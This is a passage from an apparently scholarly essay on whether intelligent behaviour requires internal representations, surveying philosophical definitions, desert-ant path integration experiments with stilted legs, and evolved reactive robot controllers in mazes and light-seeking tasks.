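In an earlier paper, *An enactivist-inspired mathematical model of cognition*, Weinstein, Sakcak and LaValle (2022) pursue a related aim without assuming representations. They ask whether an agent's past pattern of sensing and acting reliably determines what it will sense next. They call this property sufficiency and prove that an agent's distinctions can be refined to achieve it in a unique least detailed way. They present this as attunement, with no inner picture to compare with the world. An opponent could reply that an agent whose inner states met the condition would have much of what other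 researchers call a world model.

Weinstein also makes Chemero's talk of an indivisible whole more precise by proving that some systems divide into two parts over one time step but not over two. Over one step, each part can be described using only its own variables and the shared ones. Over two steps, an influence can pass from the environment's private variables through the shared ones to the agent, so a rule that covers both steps at once may no longer divide. Whether such a system divides therefore depends on how much time a single rule covers.

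## The representational position: what the agent carries inside

Defenders of representation think examples like the robot Polly and the steam-engine governor are too easy, because the agent can sense whatever it has to deal with. Polly could always see the carpet, and the governor was always connected to its engine. But someone buying coffee for tomorrow's breakfast cannot sense that breakfast, and an ant far from its nest may be unable to see or smell it. In these cases, they argue, the explanation lies mainly in what the agent carries inside.

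Experimenters can test whether an agent's behaviour depends on what it has stored by changing only that and keeping its surroundings the same. Biologists have come close to doing this with desert ants. But a critic of representations can accept their results and still deny that the ants have any, because the dispute depends largely on what "representation" means.

### What counts as a representation

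*Defusing the representation-hungry challenge* (Facchin, 2026) sets out John Haugeland's 1991 definition of representation. A system represents a thing if the thing is not reliably present, the system uses a stand-in to coordinate its behaviour with that thing, and the stand-in belongs to a general representational scheme. Facchin, a critic of representations, objects that the last condition makes the definition circular. We can avoid the circularity by taking that condition to mean that the stand-in is one of a range of possible states, each of which would systematically stand for something different.

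A simple thermostat contains a strip of two metals. One metal expands more than the other as the room warms, so the strip bends and eventually breaks the circuit that runs the boiler. The strip fails Haugeland's first condition because the air is always there to warm it. A walker's map meets all three conditions. It guides her to a village behind a hill by standing in for the ground, and a mapmaker could use the same symbols to show a different valley.

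A thermostat with a timer is harder to classify. If it turns the heating on at six so that the house is warm at seven, it is coordinating with something that hasn't happened yet. The setting stands in for the time when people get up, and other settings would stand for other times. The thermostat seems to have a representation in Haugeland's sense, so an agent can have one without being at all clever.

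In his 2007 book *Representation Reconsidered*, the philosopher William Ramsey asks instead what job makes a state a representation and not just a link in a chain of causes. A gun's firing pin moves when somebody pulls the trigger, and its movement fires the round, but nobody thinks the pin represents the finger. The thermostat's strip also seems to be just a causal link. The map has a better claim to be a representation, because the walker can use it to measure a distance she has never walked, and her answer will be right only if the layout of the map matches the layout of the ground. People also give a paper map its meaning by reading it, but the job doesn't require a reader, since the robot Toto used its map of landmarks in much the same way with nobody reading it.

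Nicholas Shea gives a less demanding account in *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018). He holds that a state represents something if the system exploits a relation between the two to do its task. The relation may be a correlation, as with the strip and the temperature, or a match in structure, as with the map and the ground. The system must achieve the task reliably in varied conditions, and must do so because evolution, learning or a designer favoured that result. The thermostat arguably qualifies, since its makers chose the strip to keep rooms at a steady temperature in all weathers.

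So the claim that intelligent behaviour needs representations is fairly modest if "representation" is used in Shea's sense, and much more ambitious if it is used in Ramsey's. Some of the best-known arguments for the claim use the word more loosely than either Shea or Ramsey does.

### Vera and Simon's reply to the interactionists

Herbert Simon and the psychologist Alonso Vera answered the interactionists in *Situated Action* (1993). They argue that Pengi and Brooks's robots are symbol systems of exactly the traditional kind. They define a symbol as a pattern that a system can compare with other patterns and that denotes something, meaning that the system can use the pattern to access that thing and affect it or be affected by it. Symbols do not have to be words, and the system need not be conscious of them.

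On this definition, Brooks's robots use symbols at every step. Once a second, the lowest layer of one robot turned its sonar readings into a small map of the direction and distance of nearby objects. One part of the layer stopped the robot if the map showed anything dead ahead. Another treated each object as if it were pushing the robot away, added up the pushes, and turned the robot in the direction of the total. According to Vera and Simon, some patterns in this process denote objects and others denote movements, with processing in between.

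Vera and Simon treat Pengi in the same way. Agre and Chapman had stressed that the-bee-that-is-chasing-me picks out different bees at different times. Vera and Simon reply that it is "a perfectly good symbol" for whichever bee is doing the chasing. If a changing reference disqualified it, "this" and "she" would not be symbols either.

Their best evidence is a program Simon had described in 1979. It solves the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of discs of different sizes. The player must move the stack from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without ever putting a disc on a smaller one. The usual program works out a series of subgoals and stores them, but Simon's stores no such list. It finds the largest disc that is not yet on the goal peg and moves it there if it can. If other discs are in the way, it picks the largest of them and tries to move that one to the remaining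 peg, and so on until it finds a disc it can move. It moves that disc, then looks at the pegs again and starts over.

When three discs start on the left peg and must end up on the right peg, the program's first goal is to move the large disc. The middle disc is in the way and the small disc is on top of it, so the program moves the small disc to the right peg. It continues like this and finishes in seven moves, the minimum. If somebody rearranges the discs halfway through, it carries on from the new position, whereas the program with stored subgoals would fail.

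This program does everything the interactionists asked for, and it is plainly symbolic. So Vera and Simon are right that using symbols does not commit a designer to detailed plans or a complete world model. They also report that people new to the puzzle often look for blocking discs, as the program does, and tend to switch to planning how to move whole stacks as they get better. This is some evidence against the view that improvisation is the mark of skill, although planning has an unusual advantage in a puzzle that changes only when the player makes a move.

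Vera and Simon conclude that there is "no evidence for cognition without at least minimal representation". This conclusion depends largely on their broad definition. They say that even in a wired-in connection between a stimulus and a response, the nerve impulse at one end denotes its cause and the impulse at the other end denotes the action. They also count the information in DNA as symbolic. By this standard, it would be hard to exclude the thermostat's strip.

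The computer scientist William Clancey objected that "symbol system" then covers vending machines, cats and people, so the term doesn't help anyone design a robot or understand the brain. Touretzky and Pomerleau (1994), in *Reconstructing physical symbol systems*, made a similar complaint after Vera and Simon counted ALVINN, a neural network that learned to steer a vehicle, as symbolic. They argued that this had "burst the seams" of the hypothesis Vera and Simon were defending.

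The objection is a good one. If every mechanism that responds differently to different things has symbols, having them cannot explain why one mechanism succeeds where another fails. Vera and Simon have a better argument, about what the vehicle needed besides the network. The vehicle, Navlab, drove itself along a half-mile suburban route with three junctions. The network could follow a road but could not decide to turn left to reach a destination, so Navlab also used a map and a planner, which took over from the network at choice points. The map represented streets that were out of sight, so it counts as a representation by any of the tests.

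### When the situation settles what to do

Kirsh (1991), in *Today the earwig, tomorrow man*, avoids arguing over the word "representation" by asking about concepts. He notes that Brooks's robots are full of wires whose signals vary with things in the world. If that is enough for representation, then Brooks accepts representations too. An agent has a concept, in Kirsh's sense, only if it can recognise what several things have in common and consider whether other things share it. Somebody with the concept "red" can think of both an apple and a still unpainted door as red.

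Kirsh first makes the best case he can for doing without concepts, using the example of a jigsaw puzzle. A piece that fits is in the right place whatever the player does next, and no correct move spoils a later one, so the player doesn't need to look ahead. The hard part is seeing which piece fits, and trying a piece in a gap makes this easier by drawing attention to the corner that matters. Kirsh calls this kind of behaviour situation-determined.

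It works only under certain conditions. The agent must be able to perceive enough cues from where it stands, and those cues must rule out actions that would cause irreversible trouble later. Kirsh lists five kinds of activity that often fail to meet them:

- dealing with other agents, whose behaviour one may have to predict
- preparing for things beyond the reach of the senses, such as future dangers
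- taking a view of the situation that is not tied to one's own position, as when following a recipe or somebody's advice
- solving problems, such as how to make room in a refrigerator for a new pot
- creative activity that nothing in the surroundings prompts, including much of speech

Making tea combines the two sorts of activity. Simple routines that respond to the cup and the spoon can handle pouring and stirring. But the person making the tea has to work out how much water to boil for the number of guests. They also have to think ahead when arranging the tray, so that everything still to come will fit and nothing will slide off on the way to the parlour, because the half-loaded tray alone does not determine where the next cup should go.

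As Kirsh understands him, Brooks answers that consulting an organised memory takes too long for most real activity. Kirsh replies that speakers choose among dozens of words within a few hundred milliseconds. This shows that using concepts can be fast, though not that people use them when they walk round furniture, and Kirsh doesn't say they do.

Kirsh's list is less convincing than the conditions behind it. Gauci and colleagues' clustering robots constantly dealt with other robots without predicting their behaviour, and Agre and Horswill's program Toast made several dishes at once without a plan. Interactionists can accept Kirsh's conditions and reply that everyday surroundings usually meet them. Kirsh describes Brooks's challenge as the claim that 97% of human activity is concept-free. Neither of them had measured this figure, and the disagreement is largely about how high it is.

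### Things that are absent and things that look nothing alike

Clark and Toribio (1994), in *Doing without representing?*, direct a similar argument at representation itself. They accept that robot insects and governors may manage without representations, but point out that these devices always have a suitable signal to respond to. They call a problem "representation-hungry" when no such signal is available, and describe two ways this can happen.

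In some problems, the thing that matters is absent. For example, a macaque that grooms a high-ranking female tends to get her support in fights, so other macaques do well to avoid fighting the groomer, and they do avoid it long after seeing the grooming. Since the grooming is over and the fight has not happened, the monkeys seem to need some record of who groomed whom.

In the other kind, the things that matter are present but share only an abstract property. Facchin's example is the pope's belongings. A ring, a robe and a staff look different, and there is no signal that all the pope's belongings give off. Clark and Toribio think an agent that treats such things alike must first classify them internally as the same kind of thing, and then act on that classification.

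They argue that nobody had yet shown how to solve these problems without representations, so the successes with simpler devices did not justify rejecting representation in general. They do not claim to have proved that the problems require representations. They also suggest treating representation as a continuum with many degrees and types, rather than as something an agent either has or lacks.

Degenaar and Myin, in *Representation-hunger reconsidered*, deny that behaviour requires a representation just because the thing it is directed at is absent. They imagine a woman who always has to walk round a sideboard in her hallway. Somebody removes the sideboard, and in the dark she still walks the same curve. Whatever guided her before still guides her now, so if she did not need a representation when the sideboard was there, removing it cannot have given her one. The argument shows that behaving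 appropriately towards an absent thing is not enough to establish a representation. But the woman learned her curve by walking round a real sideboard many times, so we can conclude less from her case about agents that deal with an absent thing in a way they have never practised.

Ramsey has a counterexample for abstract likeness, which Facchin repeats. The spark plugs in a car fire faster in response to various positions of the pedal and the cruise control, and nobody thinks this requires a representation. However, the pedal and the cruise control both work by opening the throttle, which then governs the engine. The throttle's position is a single inner state that brings different inputs together, much like the one Clark and Toribio said was needed. The car suggests that they were right that there must be such a state but too quick to assume that it must be a representation, since by Ramsey's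 standard the throttle is no more a representation than a firing pin is.

Facchin's own reply is the most recent. He argues that Clark and Toribio tacitly assume that when a thing is absent, the surroundings give no information about it. He thinks this is usually false. For example, Benedetta lands at Malpensa airport, about 60 km from Milan, and wants to see the cathedral. She has never been to the city and has no mental map of it, but her surroundings give her what she needs at every stage. She follows signs to the train, reads a metro map, counts three stops and comes up the stairs in front of the cathedral.

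Benedetta's case shows how much help people get from their surroundings, but most of her help came from signs and maps, which other people had made to stand in for places out of sight. She also had to keep in mind that she wanted the cathedral, because otherwise she would have had no reason to follow the signs to the metro rather than those to the toilets. Facchin recognises this objection and answers that he is attacking only the assumption about missing information, so he doesn't need to explain how Benedetta selects what she uses. That is fair, but his answer doesn't address cases in which the surroundings really do lack the needed information. Macaques have no external record of grooming to consult, and some ants have to get home across featureless ground.

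### Ants on stilts

*Cataglyphis fortis* is a desert ant that lives on flat ground in North Africa, often with no landmarks. A forager may wander for more than 100 m before it finds food. It then runs straight back to the nest, a tiny hole in the ground. It doesn't retrace its outward path, so it must have some other way of telling where the nest is.

Biologists call the method path integration. The ant keeps track of the direction and length of each stretch it walks, and continuously combines them into a single direction and distance home. If **d**₁, **d**₂ and so on up to **d**ₙ are the stretches, each with its own length and direction, then

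home vector = −(**d**₁ + **d**₂ + … + **d**ₙ)

An ant that has walked 30 m east and then 40 m north has a home vector of 30 m west and 40 m south, or 50 m in a straight line. If someone carries it 20 m further east, the vector does not change, so the ant should run the same 50 m in the same direction and end up 20 m east of the nest.

The desert ant gets its directions from the sun and from patterns of polarised light in the sky. How it measures distance remained unknown for much longer. Honeybees judge how far they have flown by how much scenery passes their eyes, but desert ants can judge distance in complete darkness. They are also just as accurate when carrying a load, so they do not go by effort. In 1904 somebody suggested that ants keep track of their steps, and in 2006 a team from the universities of Ulm and Zurich published the first test of the idea.

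At a site near Maharès in Tunisia, the team trained ants to walk from their nest to a feeder along a straight metal channel, 10 m long and 7 cm wide, with plain grey walls and fine sand on the floor. The researchers caught ants at the feeder, glued pig bristles to some ants' legs as stilts, and cut other ants' legs short. Then they gave each ant some food and put it in a second channel, parallel to the first but longer, with no nest in it. An ant in this channel runs steadily in the home direction until it judges that it has gone far enough. Then it makes a U-turn and searches back and forth. The researchers took the middle of this search as the ant's estimate of where the nest was.

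They later returned the altered ants to the nest and tested them again once they had walked back to the feeder on their altered legs. The table combines these results with some from a fuller report the following year. Each group had 25 ants, and the true distance was 10 m.

| Legs on the way out | Legs on the way home | Typical distance at which the ants searched |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | 10.20 m |
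| Normal | Stilts | 15.30 m |
| Normal | Feet removed | 6.95 m |
| Normal | Cut at mid-shin | 5.75 m |
| Stilts | Stilts | 10.55 m |
| Feet removed | Feet removed | 9.55 m |
| Cut at mid-shin | Cut at mid-shin | 10.25 m |

A normal ant's stride was about 13 mm, so it took roughly 770 strides to reach the feeder. The same number of strides would carry an ant 11.4 m on stilts, at 14.8 mm each, and only 6.6 m on the shortest legs, at 8.6 mm. The ants erred in these directions, but those on stilts went much further than this calculation predicts. The team suspected walking speed was responsible, because ants take longer strides when they run faster. Their first correction was not very persuasive, since it assumed that ants on stilts ran at 0.48 m/s when they had averaged 0.29 m/s. In the later report they compared strides taken at the same rate per second, and the predictions agreed with the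 distances the ants walked. Something in the ants adds up their strides, though they probably do not literally count.

The most telling comparison is between the two groups of ants on stilts. Both had the same kind of legs and ran in the same channel, yet one group searched nearly 5 m further along it than the other. The groups differed in how they had walked to the feeder. That walk was over by the time of the test, so it must have affected the run home through something the ants had retained. We could not have predicted where each group would stop from a description of the channel alone, however detailed.

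In the desert ant, the "general sense of where home lies" that Simon left unexplained is a running calculation that takes in every stretch of the journey. The ant's path also contradicts his account, because its shape doesn't come from obstacles on the ground. Even on flat, empty ground, the ant takes a winding path out because it is searching for food. It then takes a straight path home because of the information it has stored.

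Vera and Simon repeated the original story in 1993 and wrote that the ant surely does not need a central, permanent representation of its environment. They contrasted it with a chimpanzee, which can go directly to hidden food after a person has shown it the place by a roundabout route. Desert ants also find direct routes, so the contrast is less sharp than they thought. But the ants' stored information is still very limited. It gives the way to only one place, and it is useless if someone carries the ant elsewhere.

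Sommer and Wehner (2003), in *The ant's estimation of distance travelled*, used the same kind of channel to study how an ant's precision depends on how far it has gone. *Uncertainty about nest position influences systematic search strategies in desert ants* explains that small errors in the ant's compass or its measure of distance can make it miss the nest entrance, and that its uncertainty should grow on longer trips. The stored vector brings the ant close to the nest, but the ant also depends on its surroundings at the end of the run, because it has to search until it finds the entrance.

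### Whether the ant has a representation

The home vector does well on all the tests. It coordinates the ant's run with a nest the ant cannot sense, and it could have had other directions and lengths, each standing for a different place. It also does the kind of job that Ramsey asks for, because adding up the stretches of the walk gives the right answer only if the sum is related to the stretches as the nest's position is related to the ant's actual path. The vector can also be wrong. An ant that searches at 15.30 m has run exactly as its record specified, but the record no longer matched the length of its legs.

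Critics of representation can resist in two ways. The first is to say, with Degenaar and Myin, that the ant is like the woman in the hallway, going through the same motions whether or not the thing is there. This might explain the ants' behaviour in the channel, because they had at least a day to get used to the 10 m run. It does not explain their behaviour in the open desert, where an ant runs home along a line it may never have walked before. A habit of following one particular line could not produce that.

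The ant can also be described without the word "representation". Walking out raises a quantity inside the ant, walking home lowers it, and the ant begins to search when the quantity reaches zero. Chemero could say that this fully explains the result of the stilts experiment, and that calling the quantity a representation adds nothing. The description is accurate, but the biologists found the quantity by asking how an ant might measure its distance from the nest and working out what mistakes each method would produce. Without the idea that the quantity is about distance, it would be hard to say why anyone should look for it, or why 15.30 m was a mistake and not just another result.

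Gonçalves (2025), in *Enactivism and the cognitivist triad*, proposes a compromise in which scientists ascribe content to an inner state because doing so is useful for building models, not because the state has that content in itself. Gonçalves argues that enactivists, who usually reject representations, can accept them in this sense. For the ant, this removes most of the dispute, since both sides agree on what happens inside it and the ascription is clearly useful. The proposal will not satisfy those who think the vector was about the nest long before any biologist studied it, when ants were already using it to get home.

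### States that describe and direct

The ant seems to record distance in its own strides, so the same count would mean a different distance for a larger ant, or for the same ant on stilts. It uses this record to get home. Philosophers including Andy Clark, Michael Wheeler and Pete Mandik have argued that many inner states are like this, and call them action-oriented representations. Such a state both describes how things are and directs what to do, and it makes sense only in relation to a particular body and the place where that body lives.

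Wheeler's 1994 paper *Active Perception in Meaningful Worlds* discusses how a female cricket finds a singing male. The cricket's two ears are connected, so sound reaches each eardrum both from outside and from the opposite ear. How the two sounds combine depends on which way the cricket is facing. Barbara Webb built a robot that worked on this principle and tracked the song. The robot didn't need to recognise the song before deciding where to go, because only the right sort of sound had the right effect on its steering. A signal from the left ear of such a creature means something like "male on the left" and "turn left" at once.

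Mandik (2005), in *Action-Oriented Representation*, defines action-oriented representations as states that "include in their contents commands for certain behaviors". He starts with a creature much like Braitenberg's vehicles, then removes one of its two light sensors. The creature can compensate by swinging the remaining sensor from side to side and comparing the readings. If it reads 0.8 and then 0.5, the lamp is on the side where the sensor pointed first, but the readings alone do not indicate which side that was. The creature could find out by sensing the position of its muscles or by keeping a copy of the command it sent to them. In the second case, what it perceives depends partly on that command.

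People can perceive in a similar way. In experiments Mandik describes, blind and blindfolded people wore a camera connected to an array of small vibrating points on the back or abdomen. Those who controlled the camera learned to recognise faces and objects. One ducked when somebody else worked the zoom, because things seemed to be rushing closer. People who felt the vibrations but did not control the camera never felt they were perceiving objects in front of them.

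Critics have used results like these to argue against representation, on the grounds that perceiving is something people do rather than a picture they receive. Pak (2023), in *Sensorimotor Contingencies*, argues that the basic units of cognition must combine perception and action. Part of the evidence is that some neurons respond to different parts of the scene depending on where the arm is. A neuron might respond to an edge 40 degrees to the right when the arm is in the middle, and to one 60 degrees to the right when the arm reaches that way. Pak takes this as a reason to doubt that the brain stores general-purpose descriptions of the world. That doubt seems reasonable, but Mandik would also expect this finding, because a neuron that registers where things are in relation to the arm could be representing them in the form most useful for reaching.

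The weakness of the middle position is that its simplest examples are poor examples of representation. The cricket responds to a male that is singing at that moment, so its internal signal fails Haugeland's first condition and probably Ramsey's demand. Clancey's complaint about symbols then applies again, because a label broad enough to cover the cricket's ear also covers many other things. The desert ant is a much better example, although its record is less closely tied to action than the definition suggests. The ant updates its home vector throughout the outward trip but does not act on it until it has found food.

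The middle position accepts two of the four claims about the environment: the dependence claim, which everybody accepts, and the explanation claim. Nobody could work out what the ant's record amounts to from its nervous system alone. They would also need to know the length of its legs and that it lives on flat ground under an open sky. The position does not require the attribution claim, because the states it describes are inside the agent and the agent uses them. It does not require the constitution claim either. Clark accepts that claim too, but he argues for it separately, from the way people rely on things such as notebooks.

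## What a mechanism without memory can and cannot do

A desert ant on its way home keeps a running sum of its movements in memory. Its position is also the sum of those movements, but far from the nest the ant cannot sense where it is, so it needs the internal copy. An agent that can sense something about its position may not need one.

This bears on the first disagreement between the interactionists and their critics, which is about how much a reactive mechanism can do. A reactive mechanism has no memory, but the agent it controls may have one, because the agent's body and surroundings can record the past. Polly's heading recorded which way it had chosen to go, and Toast could tell from the eggs' positions which ones it had started.

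Suppose that an agent at position *x*ₜ gets the reading *s*ₜ, and that its controller *π* turns each reading directly into a movement. Then

*x*ₜ₊₁ = *x*ₜ + *π*(*s*ₜ)

and, adding up the movements since the start,

*x*ₜ = *x*₀ + *π*(*s*₀) + *π*(*s*₁) + … + *π*(*s*ₜ₋₁)

The controller uses only the latest reading, but the agent's position depends on all the earlier ones. If the position affects the next reading, those earlier readings can influence what the agent does now.

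### A cue and a junction

A simple maze shows how much difference this makes. A robot starts at the foot of a T-shaped corridor and, near the start, passes a light on its left or right. The side is chosen at random in each trial and indicates which arm of the T leads to the goal. By the time the robot reaches the junction, the light is out of sight, and the junction is the same in every trial.

Imagine that a rail holds the robot to the middle of the corridor. Its readings at the junction are then identical whichever side the light was on, so a reactive controller must turn left with the same probability, *p*, in both cases. Its chance of success is

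½ × *p* + ½ × (1 − *p*) = ½

whatever the value of *p*. No reactive rule can do better than 50 per cent on the rail, whereas a controller that could store one yes-or-no fact could succeed every time.

Without the rail, a reactive controller can also succeed every time, just by steering towards the light while it is visible and otherwise following the nearer wall. A light on the left draws the robot to the left wall, which leads it round the corner into the left arm. Carvalho and Nolfi (2016), in *Cognitive Offloading Does Not Prevent but Rather Promotes Cognitive Development*, describe this strategy as easy to discover and impossible to improve on. The junction still looks the same from the middle whichever side the light was on, but the robot arrives close to one wall, so its sensor readings differ between the two cases.

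The strategy fails if the corridor is so narrow that the robot barely fits, because the robot cannot then be noticeably nearer to one wall. It would also fail if a single tight doorway halfway along forced the robot through at the same position and angle every time. Afterwards, neither its position nor its angle would indicate which light it had passed, and its score would fall back to 50 per cent. A robot that had stored the cue internally would be unaffected.

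### Two cues and four destinations

Carvalho and Nolfi wanted a task that this trick could not solve completely. They simulated a maze with a second junction at the end of each arm, giving four possible destinations. Two green cues in the first corridor, each on the left or the right, indicated which way to turn at the first and second junctions. The robot started at a random angle, and the length of the corridors varied from trial to trial.

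The researchers used an evolutionary search to set the connections of three types of neural network. The first linked the sensors directly to the wheels, which made it reactive. The second added six internal neurons whose activity depended partly on their own previous activity, and the third also connected those neurons to one another. The researchers ran the search ten times for each type, then tested the best robots. In one test, they moved the robot partway through its run to a position and angle that would normally lead to a different destination.

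| Controller of the best robot | Trials that reached the right destination | Recovery after the researchers moved the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Reactive | 71.7% | Negligible |
| Internal neurons, not connected to one another | 92.8% | Negligible |
| Internal neurons, connected to one another | 96.3% | 60% |

A score of 71.7% is high for a controller with no memory, since a robot that always went to the same destination would be right about a quarter of the time. The robot used its position to store both cues. After two cues on the right, it travelled close to the right-hand wall, came out of the first turn on the right of the next corridor, and so turned right again. After a cue on the right and then one on the left, it travelled nearer the middle. It still turned right at the first junction, but it came out on the left of the next corridor and turned left at the end. Carvalho and Nolfi could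 predict the robot's final destination with 84% accuracy from its position and angle 40 cm before the first junction.

However, a position is a fragile record. When the cues were left and then right, sensor and motor noise often pushed the robot off course in the second corridor, and it ended up at the left-left destination in 46.7% of these trials. When the researchers moved the reactive robot, it nearly always went where its new position led.

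The robots with internal neurons also recorded the cues in their position. They used the neurons mainly to keep that record clear, by lining up before they reached the cues and keeping the routes further apart. Only the best robot with interconnected neurons also kept a usable copy internally, and only briefly. When the researchers moved this robot and then held it still for one second, it recovered in only 20% of trials. When they held it for three seconds, it never recovered.

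The evidence for an advantage from internal neurons is weaker than it appears from the table. Across all ten runs, the three types of controller did not differ significantly, and only a minority of runs produced a robot with a near-perfect score.

Carvalho and Nolfi tested whether robots would develop better inner memories if they could not use their position. They narrowed the corridors to 29 cm, so the centre of their 17 cm wide robot could move no more than 6 cm to either side of the middle. Most of the best robots then learned to reach only one of the four destinations. Randomly shifting the robots' position throughout their evolution also made them worse. But when the researchers did this in only half of the trials, they got a robot that usually recovered from being moved, even after a three-second wait.

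Carvalho and Nolfi's explanation is that a robot must always avoid walls, and wall avoidance is naturally reactive. An inner instruction to turn left would conflict with it at the start and end of every left turn. The robot can avoid this conflict by drifting towards the correct side, so that it starts to turn early. This is plausible, but they also suggest that this maze may have no solution that relies only on inner memory. Their experiments show only that their search did not find one. An engineer could presumably build a robot that stores the two cues and looks them up at the junctions.

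### Telling things apart by moving

In the maze, the robot's movements preserve information it has already received. Movement can also make things easier to distinguish. Nolfi's *Behavior and Cognition as a Complex Adaptive System* describes a small wheeled robot that had to find a cylinder in a walled arena of 60 by 35 cm and stay near it. Its eight infrared sensors responded to nearby surfaces, but their readings beside a wall largely overlapped with those beside the cylinder. The task therefore seems to require classifying ambiguous readings before deciding what to do.

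The evolved robots did not classify anything. According to the website of Nolfi's laboratory, the Laboratorio di Robotica Autonoma, a simple reactive network is enough. Nolfi summarises the robots' behaviour in four rules: turn left if something is close on the right, turn right if something is close on the left, back up if something is close in front, and otherwise go forward.

These rules have different effects because the objects have different shapes. Beside the cylinder, a left turn changes the robot's relative position so that the next reading triggers a right turn, which in turn triggers another left turn, and the robot keeps wiggling there. Beside a wall, a left turn produces a reading that triggers more turning to the left, until the robot faces away and drives off. An observer would say that the robot can tell cylinders from walls, but it does so only through a series of moves,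 and no single reading is enough to distinguish them.

Nolfi is right that the four rules are not enough to predict this behaviour. Small differences in how sharply the robot turns add up, and can prevent it from staying near the cylinder. But he goes too far when he says that an observer could hardly predict the behaviour even with a complete description of the rules, the body and the arena, since anybody with that description could run it as a simulation.

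Izquierdo-Torres and Di Paolo tested a reactive controller on two tasks that seem, from outside, to require internal states. In one, a simulated agent had to orient itself by vision, whether its sensors were normal or inverted. The same reading calls for opposite movements in the two cases, so the agent would seem to have to find out which case it is in and remember it. The other task was to discriminate between objects, much as Beer's circle-catching agent did using a network with continuing activity of its own.

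The reactive agent behaved on these tasks in ways one would not expect from a controller that only reacts. Izquierdo-Torres and Di Paolo explained this by studying both how the controller responded at each instant and how the interaction unfolded over time. Each response affected which readings came next, so the agent's behaviour depended on its recent history with its environment. They conclude that some properties of an agent's behaviour cannot be deduced from its controller alone. This is the explanation claim, and their agent is a good case for it because the controller cannot store the agent's history.

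*Power and Limits of Reactive Agents* (Nolfi, 2002) argues that there are many intermediate cases between purely reactive agents and purely representational ones. One of Nolfi's later robots, for example, followed the walls of a maze lap after lap and had to signal whenever it passed the place where it had once found a black disc. The disc was there for only a limited time, and the robot had no means of marking the spot. It used two internal neurons whose activity went through a regular cycle on each lap, so different states corresponded to different places. This record still depended on movement, because the cycle matched the robot's position only as long as the robot went round the maze in its usual way.

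### Sensations that an agent causes itself

An agent's movements can also interfere with its senses. People hear their own footsteps, and robots pick up noise from their own motors. In the classical account, the brain copies each command it sends to the muscles, predicts the sensations the movement will cause, and subtracts them from what it senses. This would explain why people cannot tickle themselves, and why they press too hard when they try to reproduce a force they felt on one finger by pushing on it with the other hand.

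Garner and Egbert (2022), in *Embodiment enables non-predictive ways of coping with self-caused sensory stimuli*, asked whether an agent has to predict in order to solve this problem. They simulated a robot with two wheels and two light sensors that had to approach a lamp and stay near it. Each motor interfered with the sensor on its own side. If *m* is the motor's activity and *ψ*(*m*) the interference it causes, then

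reading = ½ × light + ½ × *ψ*(*m*)

A robot that could predict *ψ*(*m*) could therefore recover the light exactly, by doubling the reading and subtracting the prediction. The controller was a network of ten neurons, most of them interconnected, so it was not reactive and could in principle learn the prediction. Garner and Egbert evolved robots to cope with three types of interference, and none of the best ones recovered the light this way.

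When a motor caused interference only above half power, the best robot always kept its left motor below that level, which made it slower but kept its left sensor clear. In another version, interference grew with the square of the motor's activity, so the robot could not avoid it. The robot backed towards the lamp until the light suddenly struck its right sensor, and then its right motor surged. The interference arrived with the light and strengthened the signal. The robot came to depend on this so heavily that when the researchers removed all interference, it reached the lamp from only 2 of 12 starting arrangements.

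The last type of interference flickered continually, and it flickered faster when the motor ran faster. The robot ran its motors hard, so the flicker was rapid, and it passed the lamp slowly, so the light lasted longer. Its sensor neurons could then respond to the difference, because only the lamp kept them fully active through the low points of the flicker.

So the robot did not need prediction when it could avoid the interference, make it coincide with the light, or make it vary at a very different rate from the light. Each strategy requires some control over what reaches the sensors. Garner and Egbert accept that an agent may well need a representation to distinguish inputs that really are identical. They suggest that laboratory experiments come close to this situation by restricting how people can move, and so may exaggerate the role of prediction in everyday life.

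The study is good evidence that dealing with self-caused sensations does not always require a predictive model. It is weaker evidence about what evolution or learning would usually produce, because Garner and Egbert started each search from robots that could already find the lamp without interference. Small changes to how those robots moved were probably easier to reach than a new mechanism for prediction. The study does not explain the experiments on people either, because the robots did not damp down self-caused sensations as people seem to.

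### Leaving marks

An agent's position can store only limited information and changes whenever the agent moves, whereas a mark can stay where the agent leaves it. Chandrasekharan and Stewart give examples from animals in *Reactive Agents Learn to Add Epistemic Structures to the World*. Wood mice put leaves and twigs at places they want to find again, and red foxes urinate on food stores they have emptied, which saves them from searching there again.

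Chandrasekharan and Stewart simulated agents that could learn to do something similar. Ten agents travelled back and forth between a home and a target on a 30-by-30 grid. At each step an agent could wander at random, move towards the nearby square that seemed most like home or most like the target, or stay put and make its own square more like one or the other. These marks spread and faded with time. Nothing in the program connected making marks with following them, and marking took time that an agent could have spent travelling. The only feedback was a small penalty for every step until the agent got home from the target.

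The agents learned to spend 58% of their time making marks. Even so, by the end of a run they completed a round trip in about 150 steps, half as many as agents that could not make marks needed. The marks also helped the other agents, although each agent was learning only to reduce its own effort.

Chandrasekharan and Stewart call these agents reactive, but that isn't quite accurate, because each agent had two small internal memories, one for whether it had reached the target yet and one for how long ago it had last made a mark. When the researchers removed any of the agents' sensors, including these memories, learning no longer produced a significant improvement. The marks saved the agents a great deal of searching, but the agents still needed a bit or two of internal memory. This makes sense, because a trail towards home is useful only to an agent that can tell when it should be going home.

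In *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary*, Martin, Mince and colleagues (2026) begin to develop a mathematical theory of such marks. They define an artifact as an observation that guarantees the agent made some particular different observation earlier. If Alice folds down the corner of a page whenever she stops reading, seeing a folded page guarantees that she saw the same page unfolded before. They prove that if a history of *m* observations contains an artifact, a history of *m* − 1 observations gives just as much information about what comes next. In this example, Alice can drop the earlier observation because the fold implies it.

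The guarantee is a strict condition. If Alice's brother sometimes folds pages too, the fold is no longer an artifact in this sense, though it is still a useful clue.

Martin and colleagues also trained simulated agents to find a goal on a grid, with or without a visible path. When the shortest path was displayed, an agent with 16 adjustable weights for each action earned more reward than an agent with 64 weights and no path. This shows that a visible path can greatly reduce what an agent has to learn. The result is less clearly about memory, because the researchers laid the path themselves and it showed where to go, not where the agent had been. In a further experiment, the path formed as the agent moved, more like a trail of breadcrumbs, and they report the effect there too. But the weights hold what an agent has learned over many attempts, not a record of its current journey.

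### Situations that look alike

All these agents depend on a difference they can sense. When two situations require different actions but give the same sensor reading, a reactive controller has to treat them alike.

Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan (1994), in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*, show how much reward an agent can lose by having no memory. Their example amounts to two rooms that look identical, each with buttons A and B. In each room, one button gives a reward *R* and moves the agent to the other room, while the other gives a penalty of *R* and leaves the agent where it is. The buttons swap roles between the rooms. Each step of delay multiplies the value of a reward by a factor *γ* between 0 and 1.

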